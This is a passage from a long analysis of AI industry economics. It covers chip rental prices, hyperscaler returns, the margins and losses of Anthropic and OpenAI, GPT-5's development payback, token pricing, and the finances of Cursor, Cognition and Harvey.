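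An owner's contracts determine how much of this affects it. A cloud company that signed a three-year deal at launch kept its $3.05 through the slump, as long as its customer kept paying. One that signed for three years in mid-2025 is still collecting $1.70 while a competitor gets $2.40.

The recovery in rents still helps the clouds' accounts, because it suggests that older chips keep earning money for longer than many people feared. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour several years after launch supports the assumption that chips last five or six years. It is weaker evidence about the chips that clouds are buying now, because rents rose during a shortage that these companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end.

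### Advertising, software and stakes in labs

Hyperscalers can earn a return on AI chips without renting them to anyone. Google uses them in its search engine, where its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says AI investments are increasing the number of queries. Queries grew at their fastest rate in five years.

So far the extra queries have brought in less extra advertising than one might expect. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first and 17% in the second. Paid clicks on Google's own sites rose 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months, and the price of each click rose 4%. One explanation is that people ask Google more questions but get their answers without clicking on an ad. If so, users benefit from AI but Google earns nothing from that benefit.

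The investment could still be worthwhile if Google would have lost users to ChatGPT without it. Each percentage point of search growth is worth a little under $600 million a quarter. If AI prevented a 10% fall in search revenue, it would protect more than $6 billion a quarter, about a fifth of Google Cloud's revenue. Nobody can calculate the actual amount protected from Alphabet's accounts, because it depends on what would have happened without the investment.

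Microsoft sells its AI assistant, Copilot, as an add-on to its office software, and had 30 million paid seats by the end of June. If each seat brought in $20 a month (an invented figure), the total would be $1.8 billion a quarter, far less than the $10 billion from OpenAI. But Copilot's income is spread over many more customers. Also, 90% of its queries now use a feature that chooses among AI models to balance quality, speed and cost, so Microsoft can move work away from a lab that raises its price.

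When computing capacity is scarce, Microsoft gives up rental income by using chips itself, even if they are fully depreciated. Herrera notes that Microsoft has struggled to balance its partners' computing needs with those of its own models. It should use a chip for Copilot only if the chip earns more there than Azure would charge for it. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because Microsoft doesn't publish its internal prices.

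The hyperscalers also own stakes in AI labs, and changes in the value of those stakes can distort reported profits. Amazon's net income fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Microsoft gained $207 million on its OpenAI investments, after losing $3.1 billion on them a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Excluding that gain and loss, Microsoft's net income grew 18% rather than 32%.

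A stake in a lab lets a cloud company share in the lab's success if the lab turns out to make the profits. But shares in its largest customer are a poor way for a cloud company to spread its risk, because the stake and the backlog would both lose value if the lab failed.

### Amazon's Ergo and other ways to sell computing

Amazon offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers through Bedrock. Jassy expects there to be six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, and he expects most large companies to use more than one. That much competition among its suppliers would benefit Amazon.

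Amazon has also begun to supply a cheap model itself, the open-weight Ergo, which it released on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost.

Amazon's income could fall at first. In the earlier example of a $100 partner sale, a cloud company that also supplied the lab's computing would receive $65. A customer who moved the same work to Ergo would pay $10, so Amazon would need six and a half times as many tasks to earn as much revenue. During a shortage, income per hour of chip time matters more. Ergo would earn more per hour than Claude only if it needed less than about 15% of the chip time Claude uses for the same work.

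Ergo makes more sense as preparation for a time when chips are plentiful. Amazon will then have capacity to fill, and a cheap model lets customers automate work that isn't worth Claude's price. Ergo also gives Amazon an alternative to the labs' models when it negotiates with them, at least for simpler tasks.

But anyone can download Ergo and run it on Google's or Microsoft's chips, so Amazon pays the whole cost of training it and shares the extra demand for computing with its rivals. As the largest of the three clouds, Amazon can expect the largest share of that demand. Ergo will also take some sales from Anthropic, which Amazon partly owns.

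## Judging the model labs

The cloud companies' largest customers are model labs, so the value of the clouds' backlog depends on what the labs can earn from their models. Those earnings are hard to judge from a lab's accounts, which mix two kinds of cost. Serving cost is the cost of the computing that answers customers' requests, and it grows with sales. Training and research costs go toward the next model, which customers can't buy yet.

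A lab can make money on every model it releases and still lose more each year. In this invented example, the lab trains each model in one year and sells it only in the next.

| Year | Training the next model | Revenue from the current model | Serving cost | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion (model A) | – | – | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $4 billion (model B) | $3 billion | $1 billion | −$2 billion |
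| 3 | $16 billion (model C) | $12 billion | $4 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $16 billion (model D) | $48 billion | $16 billion | +$16 billion |

After serving costs, models A, B and C each earn twice what they cost to train. The company still loses money for three years because it is always training a model that costs several times as much as the one it is selling. It turns a profit in the first year its training budget stops growing. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) attributes roughly this account to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic.

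If a rival releases a better model halfway through year 4 and all of C's customers leave, C earns $16 billion after serving costs instead of $32 billion, and the company only breaks even. The gross margin is 67% in both cases. A high gross margin alone therefore doesn't show that a lab's business works. That also depends on how long each model keeps selling and whether the lab can ever stop increasing its training budget.

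### Anthropic's margin, measured three ways

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to go public. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions.

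Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* reports an 85% margin, as high as a very good software company's. If that is the gross margin for the half-year, the direct cost of serving customers was about $2.4 billion. But Anthropic's total expense for computing and infrastructure was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 85% would therefore leave out about $6.5 billion of computing. Most of that presumably went on training and research. Some may have gone on serving free Claude users, which a lab can count as marketing.

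| Subtracted from first-half revenue of $16.3 billion | Amount | Left over | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost implied by an 85% margin | $2.4 billion | $13.8 billion | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| All operating expenses | $17.0 billion | −$0.7 billion | −4% |

The first margin helps show whether another customer is worth having. The second is better for judging the business, because a lab that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model. Analysts have quoted both kinds of figure as Anthropic's "gross margin". Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated it at about 44% for the second quarter, while Nishball and colleagues put the margin on the computing that serves customers at over 70%. The estimates probably differ because they subtract different costs.

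Anthropic's gross reporting of partner sales also raises its 85% margin a little. If the clouds' commissions were a hypothetical $2 billion, net reporting would lower the margin to about 83%. Leaving out training has a much larger effect.

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares. These instruments rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat the increase as an expense even though no cash left the company. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. It looks much less capital-intensive than Amazon or Alphabet because it mostly rents its computing from companies that do the capital spending themselves.

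Anthropic publishes a measure it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by total computing costs. It was below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so revenue did not cover computing costs. It rose to about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second, when Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. That was its only profitable quarter in the last seven.

### Short-term computing and the third-quarter loss

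Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blames the loss in particular on $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than computing under multi-year ones, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program.

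The donation charge has little to do with the economics of selling AI. Without it, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. So the loss by itself doesn't show that the business got worse.

The short-term computing is more informative. If it cost 50% more than the same capacity on a long contract (again an invented figure), Anthropic would have paid whoever had spare chips a premium of about $1.7 billion, more than the $1.4 billion it would have had left without the donation charge.

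Compute efficiency also seems to have stopped improving. MarketWatch reports that computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in expenses over nine months. Subtracting what Anthropic spent on them in the first half of the year leaves at least $8.3 billion for the third quarter, so each dollar of computing brought in no more than about $2.04 of revenue.

Growth slowed at the same time, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the newer Claude Fable had problems over how long Anthropic retains customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also think that customers use less AI in summer. *Anthropic's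 financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. One quarter of results isn't enough to tell whether the slowdown reflects a weak run of models, which would be temporary, or a more lasting limit on demand.

### OpenAI's larger loss on smaller revenue

OpenAI has not published quarterly accounts, so its figures come from investor documents that reporters have seen. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

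| Quarter to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | About +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 15% | −109% |
| Result after share-based pay and donation charges | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |

Both adjusted figures leave out share-based pay, so they are fairly comparable. The revenue figures are less comparable because the two labs treat partner sales differently. Counting those sales in full raised OpenAI's September run-rate by about 40%. The same increase would raise its quarterly revenue to $14 billion and change its adjusted margin to −78%, without reducing the loss.

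Part of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from free users. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion in 2025 on computing for all its users, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. Nearly half of the spending therefore went to free users. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. At the end of September, more than 11,900 of its customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each paid more than $10 million.

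OpenAI is moving in the same direction. According to 金融界, its president, Greg Brockman, said its business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue. If business sales were half of the quarter's total, they supplied about three quarters of the growth. Advertising, the obvious way to earn money from free users, is still small. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in August OpenAI put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, about 2% of the company's run-rate.

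OpenAI's operating loss is shrinking relative to sales. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the latest quarter, the loss was $1.35 per dollar, including share-based pay. But the two adjusted margins imply that revenue grew by about $3.3 billion from one quarter to the next while costs grew by about $4.1 billion. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the extra cost went on serving new customers and how much on future models. The split matters because training costs could pay off later, while customers who cost more to serve than they pay only add to the loss.

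### Whether GPT-5 repaid its development

The best public attempt to separate the two kinds of cost for one model is the study of GPT-5 by Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, working with Exponential View. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so the study covers the "GPT-5 bundle", which is everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025.

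The revenue estimate was based on OpenAI's reported monthly sales. The estimate of serving costs used the year's spending, which was assumed to follow the same monthly pattern as revenue. Staff costs came from headcounts, salary filings and reports of share awards, with 40% assigned to running models rather than developing them.

| GPT-5 bundle | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Computing to serve paid and free users | 4.3 |
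| Staff who run the products | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 |
| Left before research and development | −0.1 |

Counting only the cost of computing, OpenAI's gross margin was about 30%, with a likely range of 25% to 45%. After its other costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, and its agreement to share about 20% of revenue with Microsoft pushed it into a loss. Epoch revised these figures in March 2026 after hearing from people familiar with the matter, raising its estimate of serving costs and no longer counting the computing for free users as a marketing expense.

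Sevilla and colleagues measured GPT-5's development cost as OpenAI's research spending between the April release of its previous flagship, o3, and the August release of GPT-5. That spending was about $5 billion, compared with roughly $2 billion of gross profit during GPT-5's time at the top. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to repay its development, but it had four, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

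Epoch acknowledges that the choice of those months is arbitrary. Some of the $5 billion paid for products and experiments unrelated to GPT-5, and some of the research behind GPT-5 happened before April. That research also presumably helped OpenAI build later models. The result depends less on how free users are treated. If half of the serving cost counts as marketing to free users, gross profit rises to about $4 billion, still short of $5 billion. Epoch discloses that it does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic, though its result is not flattering to either company.

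In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover the cost of serving them, all of that quarter's research and every other operating expense. This is in one respect a harder test than the one applied to GPT-5, because it counts the cost of research on more expensive successors, while the GPT-5 test counted only the research that preceded the model. Anthropic passed it for one quarter, during the fastest growth in its history. The GPT-5 result is therefore not a general rule about AI models, though it may still describe OpenAI.

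### Two accounts of who keeps the money

SemiAnalysis and the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo looked at these businesses in the spring of 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

Nishball and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, argue that the labs have gone from keeping almost none of the value that AI creates to keeping most of it. They date the change to December 2025, when AI agents began to do long tasks well enough to replace hours of skilled work. SemiAnalysis itself was spending on tokens at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, and its token bill had reached about 30% of what it pays its employees. The firm doesn't expect competition to reduce the labs' margins, because customers pay more for the best model and computing is so scarce that no single lab can serve everyone, so each can charge according to what its tokens are worth.

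Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI creates enormous value but think the model labs will not capture most of it. Customers can change labs easily, a few chip and memory companies control the labs' supplies, and each lab has to put whatever it earns into the next training run or fall behind. They also argue that a slightly better model is worth little to most organizations. For example, a tax authority that wants AI to flag fraud still has to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and last year's model can already do much of the analysis.

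The labs' falling costs help explain why SemiAnalysis is so confident. In its tests on an open-weight model, software improvements alone raised the number of tokens that one Nvidia chip produces per second about 14-fold. Nvidia's newer systems produced about 17 times as many tokens as its older ones for a total cost only 70% higher, which cuts the cost per token by about 90%. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025. If a lab with a 38% margin made the same price cut while its costs per token fell by 90%, its margin would rise to 81%. Anthropic replaced only some of its older chips, so the lower estimate of just over 70% is believable.

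The two accounts agree that costs have fallen but differ on whether competition from rivals, whose costs are falling in the same way, will force the labs to pass the savings on to customers.

### Falling prices and the premium for new models

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. If a model's price fell at that rate from launch, it would halve about every three months. If customers also never bought more, the model's lifetime revenue would be less than five months' worth at its launch rate. And if serving costs fell in step with the price, a model like GPT-5, which needed ten months of gross profit at its starting rate to cover its development cost, would never recover that cost.

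Labs escape this by replacing the model. A customer who bought the best Claude a year ago will usually buy the best Claude today instead of last year's quality at a thirteenth of the price. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much its prices fell. Nolan reports that price reductions in new model versions, together with contractual discounts, lowered revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have been. Continued for a year, that would be a fall of around 13%, far smaller than the 13-fold fall in the price of last year's quality.

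Anthropic's prices support the same reading. In the spring, regular Opus cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos at five times those prices, and a faster version of Opus cost six times as much as the regular one. Nishball and colleagues say they would pay six times the Mythos price for a fast Mythos. This suggests that some customers value the best model highly, though an AI research firm is hardly a typical buyer. It is also some evidence against the idea that labs capture nearly all the value, because a customer who would gladly pay more is keeping some of it.

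List prices exaggerate what customers pay, in any case. An AI agent rereads the same documents at every step of a task, and Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million tokens for text that the model has recently processed and stored. SemiAnalysis's own work uses about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of the input comes from storage. Taking 91%, the cost of 301 million tokens works out as follows:

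(273 × $0.50) + (27 × $5) + (1 × $25) = $296.50

That is $0.99 per million tokens, for a model with a list price of $25 per million output tokens. Comparing labs by their output prices can therefore mislead, since output makes up less than a tenth of this customer's bill.

The third quarter is harder to fit with SemiAnalysis's forecast. Computing was still scarce, so by SemiAnalysis's argument the labs should not have needed to compete on price. Yet The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", and OpenAI's business sales doubled that quarter while Anthropic's growth slowed. Anthropic's adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Nolan attributes mainly to expensive short-term computing. But adding back the $600 million without changing costs would have brought the margin to about 18%, so lower prices mattered too.

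This evidence suggests that the premium goes to whichever lab has the best model at the time. Anthropic earned it in the spring and had to share it by the autumn. The evidence doesn't prove that customers left Anthropic for OpenAI, as both grew by nearly half in three months. Even SemiAnalysis distinguishes between the labs. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) described Anthropic as the clear winner in making money from AI models and OpenAI as unfocused. A premium that moves between labs can earn one of them a lot of money for a few quarters without making the whole layer profitable.

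### Open-weight rivals and the OpenRouter figures

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models limit what the leading labs can charge. Their best evidence is probably that the combined token share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on OpenRouter fell from 72% to 33% in a year.

Even though their share of tokens fell, the three companies sold more tokens at the end of the year than at the start if total tokens on OpenRouter grew at least 2.2-fold. Their share of spending also fell much less than their share of tokens. If their tokens cost ten times as much as everyone else's throughout the year, for example, their share of spending fell from 96% to 83%.

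OpenRouter's users also shop around more than most customers do. Its figures don't include a bank that buys Claude through its usual cloud company, or anyone with a ChatGPT subscription. Over roughly the same period, most customers' money went to OpenAI and Anthropic instead. Epoch AI found that the two companies' combined revenue run-rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. At its latest count, every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese labs, was below $1 billion a year.

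The low revenue of Chinese labs understates how much people use their models, because a developer may earn nothing when someone downloads its open-weight model and runs it on rented chips. The revenue comparison also doesn't measure how many tasks OpenAI and Anthropic would have won at higher prices. A cheap model can limit what a lab charges without taking many of its customers, as the poor substitute did in the bargaining example.

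How strongly open models limit the leading labs' prices depends on the task. In the spring, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, while Opus cost $5 and $25. Nishball and colleagues say Kimi put very little pressure on Opus because open models are noticeably worse at real professional work. But customers seem unlikely to keep paying five times as much for tasks where both models succeed, such as sorting emails or summarizing short documents. OpenRouter's users may have been the first to make that distinction. If so, the leading labs will gradually lose the easy work and keep the hard work, and their profits will depend on how much hard work there is.

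### Whether the labs must reinvest everything

The claim that suppliers squeeze the labs looks weaker in the latest accounts than it did a year ago. Anthropic's computing bill was about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Some of that improvement comes from Nvidia and TSMC charging less than the market would bear, and they could raise their prices. OpenAI depends more on a single supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

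Garicano and Saa-Requejo also noted in the spring that Anthropic expected a second-quarter profit of about $559 million and then a return to losses. Anthropic earned more than that in the second quarter. It made a loss in the third, as expected, but only because of the donation charge.

Anthropic also hasn't had to spend every dollar it earned. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand. It has since promised much of its future income to suppliers, committing about $895 billion, so its spending in the first half of 2026 may turn out to be unusually low.

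Reinvestment becomes unsustainable only if training costs grow faster than revenue. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Suppose a lab spends 40% of its revenue on training and its training costs rise at that rate. If revenue triples each year, the share falls to 32% after one year and about 26% after two. If revenue grows by only 50% a year, training takes 64% of revenue after one year and more than all of it after two.

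A 2.4-fold yearly increase is about 24% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twice that fast in its slow third quarter, so for now it is growing faster than the cost of training. The estimate covers only single training runs, and a lab's whole research budget could grow faster or slower.

OpenAI's total costs, excluding share-based pay, also grew by about 24% in the third quarter. If they kept rising at that rate and revenue kept growing by 50% a quarter, the company would break even in about a year, with revenue of around $50 billion a quarter. If revenue growth slowed to 30% a quarter, which is still very fast, breaking even would take about four years and require quarterly revenue of more than $650 billion. No company has sales close to that, so OpenAI would have to slow its spending long before then.

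## Judging application companies and the gains of users

An application company's prospects depend mainly on how much of its revenue goes to labs, how that share changes as customers use the product more, how easily it can change models, and whether it owns anything a lab would struggle to copy.

Cursor, the coding assistant in Exponential View's $100 example, is the most closely watched case. In that example, its maker, Anysphere, paid the labs about $60. The Information reports that Cursor's actual gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending January 2026, which means that every $100 of sales cost $123 to deliver.

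### When subscribers use more

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a typical subscriber uses a million tokens, for which the application company pays a lab $8. The gross margin is 60%. A year later the token price has halved, but the subscriber uses three times as many tokens, so the model cost has risen to 3 × $4, or $12, and the margin has fallen to 40%.

gross margin = 1 − (tokens used × price per token) ÷ subscription price

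The margin falls whenever usage grows by a larger factor than the token price shrinks. Here usage could have doubled without reducing the margin, but a fivefold rise would have sent the whole $20 to the lab. Coding agents make such jumps quite likely, because a programmer who used to ask for a few lines at a time can now leave an agent working for hours. The token price also may not halve if subscribers insist on the newest model.

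Usage pricing passes this risk to the customer. The company in the example might charge 2.5 times its model cost, which also comes to $20 at the start. Or it might keep the $20 subscription, include 1.5 million tokens, and charge $10 for each additional million.

| After usage triples and the token price halves | Customer pays | Model cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | $20 | $12 | $8 | 40% |
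| 2.5 times model cost | $30 | $12 | $18 | 60% |
| Subscription with an allowance | $35 | $12 | $23 | 66% |

These figures assume that customers won't use the product less when each extra task costs money, but many will. Usage pricing also makes the lab's price visible. A customer who sees that the application company charges 2.5 times the cost of the tokens may start buying them directly from the lab.

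The average cost per subscriber can also hide a few very expensive ones. If nine subscribers each cost $4 a month and the tenth costs $44, the average is $8 and a $20 flat plan still has a 60% margin. But a competitor can profitably offer the light users a $10 plan. If all nine switch, the first company is left with one subscriber who pays $20 and costs $44.

### Cursor's revenue and margin

Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in November 2025 to $2.7 billion in the spring of 2026, according to The Information. Asplund, writing for the research firm Sacra in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, estimates that it had reached about $4 billion by the company's sale in June, with a gross margin of about −20%. Oninvest cites a Forbes source for a similar revenue figure.

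Cursor's two main groups of customers seem to cost very different amounts to serve. Newcomer described this difference before the sale and added that Cursor's overall margin varied from week to week. Devtake, summarizing a TechCrunch report, says sales to large companies had begun to make a gross profit, while individual developers still cost more than they paid. Individuals can subscribe for $20 or $200 a month.

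These reports are hard to reconcile. Dina (2026) reports in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that annualized revenue from businesses was about $2.6 billion, or roughly 65% of the $4 billion. If sales to businesses earned a gross margin of 10% and the company as a whole earned −20%, the margin on individual developers must have been about −76%, meaning they received service that cost $176 to provide for every $100 they paid. Some heavy users surely did, but an average that bad seems unlikely, so Asplund's −20% may be an older figure that no longer applied in June.

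Some startups, including Cursor according to The Information, record part of their model costs as marketing, which raises their gross margin. A safer way to judge an application company is by the share of revenue it pays to labs for any purpose, including the cost of free trials.

### Suppliers that sell coding tools themselves

Anthropic is both Cursor's most important supplier and its strongest competitor. It released its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. 鲍's Chinese account of Cursor's history, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, reports that Anthropic executives had privately told Cursor's leaders that the tool was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. By February 2026 Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Asplund estimates that OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, had reached $1 billion in January.

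A lab has a cost advantage over an application company that buys its tokens because the lab doesn't pay its own markup. Suppose Cursor pays Anthropic $20 for the tokens a developer uses, and those tokens cost Anthropic $6 to produce. Cursor loses money on this developer if it charges less than $20. Anthropic can charge $15 for the same usage through Claude Code and keep $9.

But Anthropic would have made $14 on the developer by supplying Cursor, so it makes $5 less by winning this customer directly. Undercutting Cursor makes sense only if Cursor might have sent the work elsewhere. If Cursor sends half of such work to other labs' models, Anthropic can expect only $7 from supplying it, which is less than the $9 from selling directly. An application company's freedom to change models therefore protects it from a high token price but also gives its supplier a reason to go after its customers.

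Cursor and Anthropic once depended on each other more equally. 鲍 cites an unnamed Cursor employee's claim that Cursor once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's run-rate had reached $81 billion by October. If Cursor's revenue was $4 billion a year and its margin −20% at the time of the sale, its costs were about $4.8 billion a year. Even if all of that had gone to Anthropic, it would be only 6% of Anthropic's run-rate, so losing Cursor would now do Anthropic much less harm than it once would have.

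A supplier can also refuse to sell. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, another coding startup, during acquisition talks. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after Cursor changed owners, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed to end access on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of control, and that OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms.

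Cursor co-founder Michael Truell responded that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). This suggests Cursor can manage without them, but traffic doesn't measure how many customers choose Cursor because it offers every leading model. OpenAI also withheld its future models during the notice period, just before the release of Astra. Users can still connect their own OpenAI accounts, though this doesn't work with all of Cursor's features (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

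### Cursor's own models

Truell called an urgent company meeting on January 5, 2026, and told employees that Cursor had to build its own models. The company developed its Composer series from Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor says its own work made up more than 85% of what went into Composer 2.5, which it released in May.

Switching even part of its work to a cheaper model could raise Cursor's gross margin a lot. Suppose $110 of the $123 that Cursor spent to earn $100 went to labs for the use of their models. Moving half of that usage to a model that cost a quarter as much to run would save about $41. Cursor's direct costs would fall to $82, and its gross margin would rise from −23% to 18%.

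The improvement in gross margin would overstate the gain to shareholders, because gross margin excludes the cost of developing Composer, which is counted as research. Like the labs, Cursor now also has to replace its model when a better one comes out. Starting from an open-weight model keeps that cost much lower than a lab's, as long as someone else continues to release good ones.

Cursor can also save money by choosing a model for each task. The jobs site Simplify reports that Cursor released a feature in July that does this, and that the feature cut costs by 30% to 50% for three large customers compared with using Claude Opus 4.8 for every request. Three customers, presumably ones that did well, are weak evidence. Cursor would keep the saving under a flat subscription, but under usage pricing it goes to the customer.

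### Why SpaceX paid $60 billion

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI lab xAI in February 2026. In April it obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to 鲍, if SpaceX had decided not to buy, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion plus computing of equal value. The companies completed the all-stock deal on August 14. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) says access to SpaceX's chips will let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

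SpaceX gained a product that competes with Claude Code and Codex. Fortune (2026) also names Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules as competitors, and reports that SpaceX's AI division was training a model jointly with Cursor before the sale. Asplund adds that SpaceX wanted Cursor's record of how developers accept, reject and edit AI-proposed code. That record is probably the most valuable thing Cursor owned that a lab did not, though Claude Code and Codex now collect similar records from their own users.

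The $60 billion price was about 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue. For SpaceX to earn 5% a year on that price, Cursor would have to make $3 billion in annual profit. At a net margin of 20%, that takes $15 billion of revenue, nearly four times what it had in June. Cursor's founders and investors therefore gained a lot from a business that had not shown it could make a profit from its customers. They received SpaceX shares, so their gain now also depends on SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses.

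SpaceX has not reported Cursor's results separately since the sale. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). With revenue of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have added about $530 million in the 48 days after the deal closed, or roughly a tenth of the increase.

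Most of the rest probably came from renting out computing. Asplund says that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month and Google has agreed to pay it $920 million, although both can end their contracts. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic's Claude Code in coding tools. At the agreed rate, it earns nearly four times as much a month from renting chips to Anthropic as Cursor earned from all its customers in June.

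### Independent companies in coding and law

Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, has stayed independent and grown quickly despite competition from Claude Code and Codex. Asplund puts its annualized revenue at $492 million in April 2026. Cognition (2026) announced that it had passed $1 billion on September 25. *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the figure was above $1.4 billion by early December.

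Cognition's growth doesn't show whether it makes a profit. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reports surging revenue at several application companies, but its title also mentions Cognition's high cash burn. Investors valued Cognition at more than 50 times its annualized revenue, compared with 15 times for Cursor. At a net margin of 20%, Cognition would need almost $20 billion in revenue to earn 5% on $78 billion. Part of the difference in multiples may reflect Cognition's independence, since OpenAI has no reason to fear that Cognition will hand its models to a rival lab. It may also reflect what investors were willing to pay in December.

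Harvey sells law firms an assistant that searches documents and drafts contracts. It reported annual recurring revenue of about $190 million at the start of 2026, and in March it said that more than 100,000 lawyers used the product. Its revenue is therefore roughly $160 a month per lawyer, eight times the price of Cursor's basic plan. If each lawyer used $30 of tokens a month (an invented figure), model costs would take less than a fifth of Harvey's revenue. Harvey does not publish its margin, so outsiders cannot check the actual share.

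Harvey began with OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025, so it can switch suppliers. It is also protected by work that a lab would find tedious to copy for every profession, such as connecting to a firm's document store and keeping one client's files away from another client's lawyers. That protection has limits. In February 2026 Anthropic released a legal add-on for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which own large legal databases, fell more than 10% in a day. Investors evidently thought that a lab could enter the field, although the fall in share prices doesn't prove they were right.

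### What surveys find about margins

Cursor is an extreme case. For its January 2026 *State of AI* snapshot, the investment firm ICONIQ surveyed about 300 executives at software companies about their AI products. The average gross margin on these products was 41% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and the executives expected 52% in 2026. Established software companies often have gross margins of 75% or more. ICONIQ is an investor in Anthropic, and the executives had an incentive to be optimistic in their 2026 forecast.

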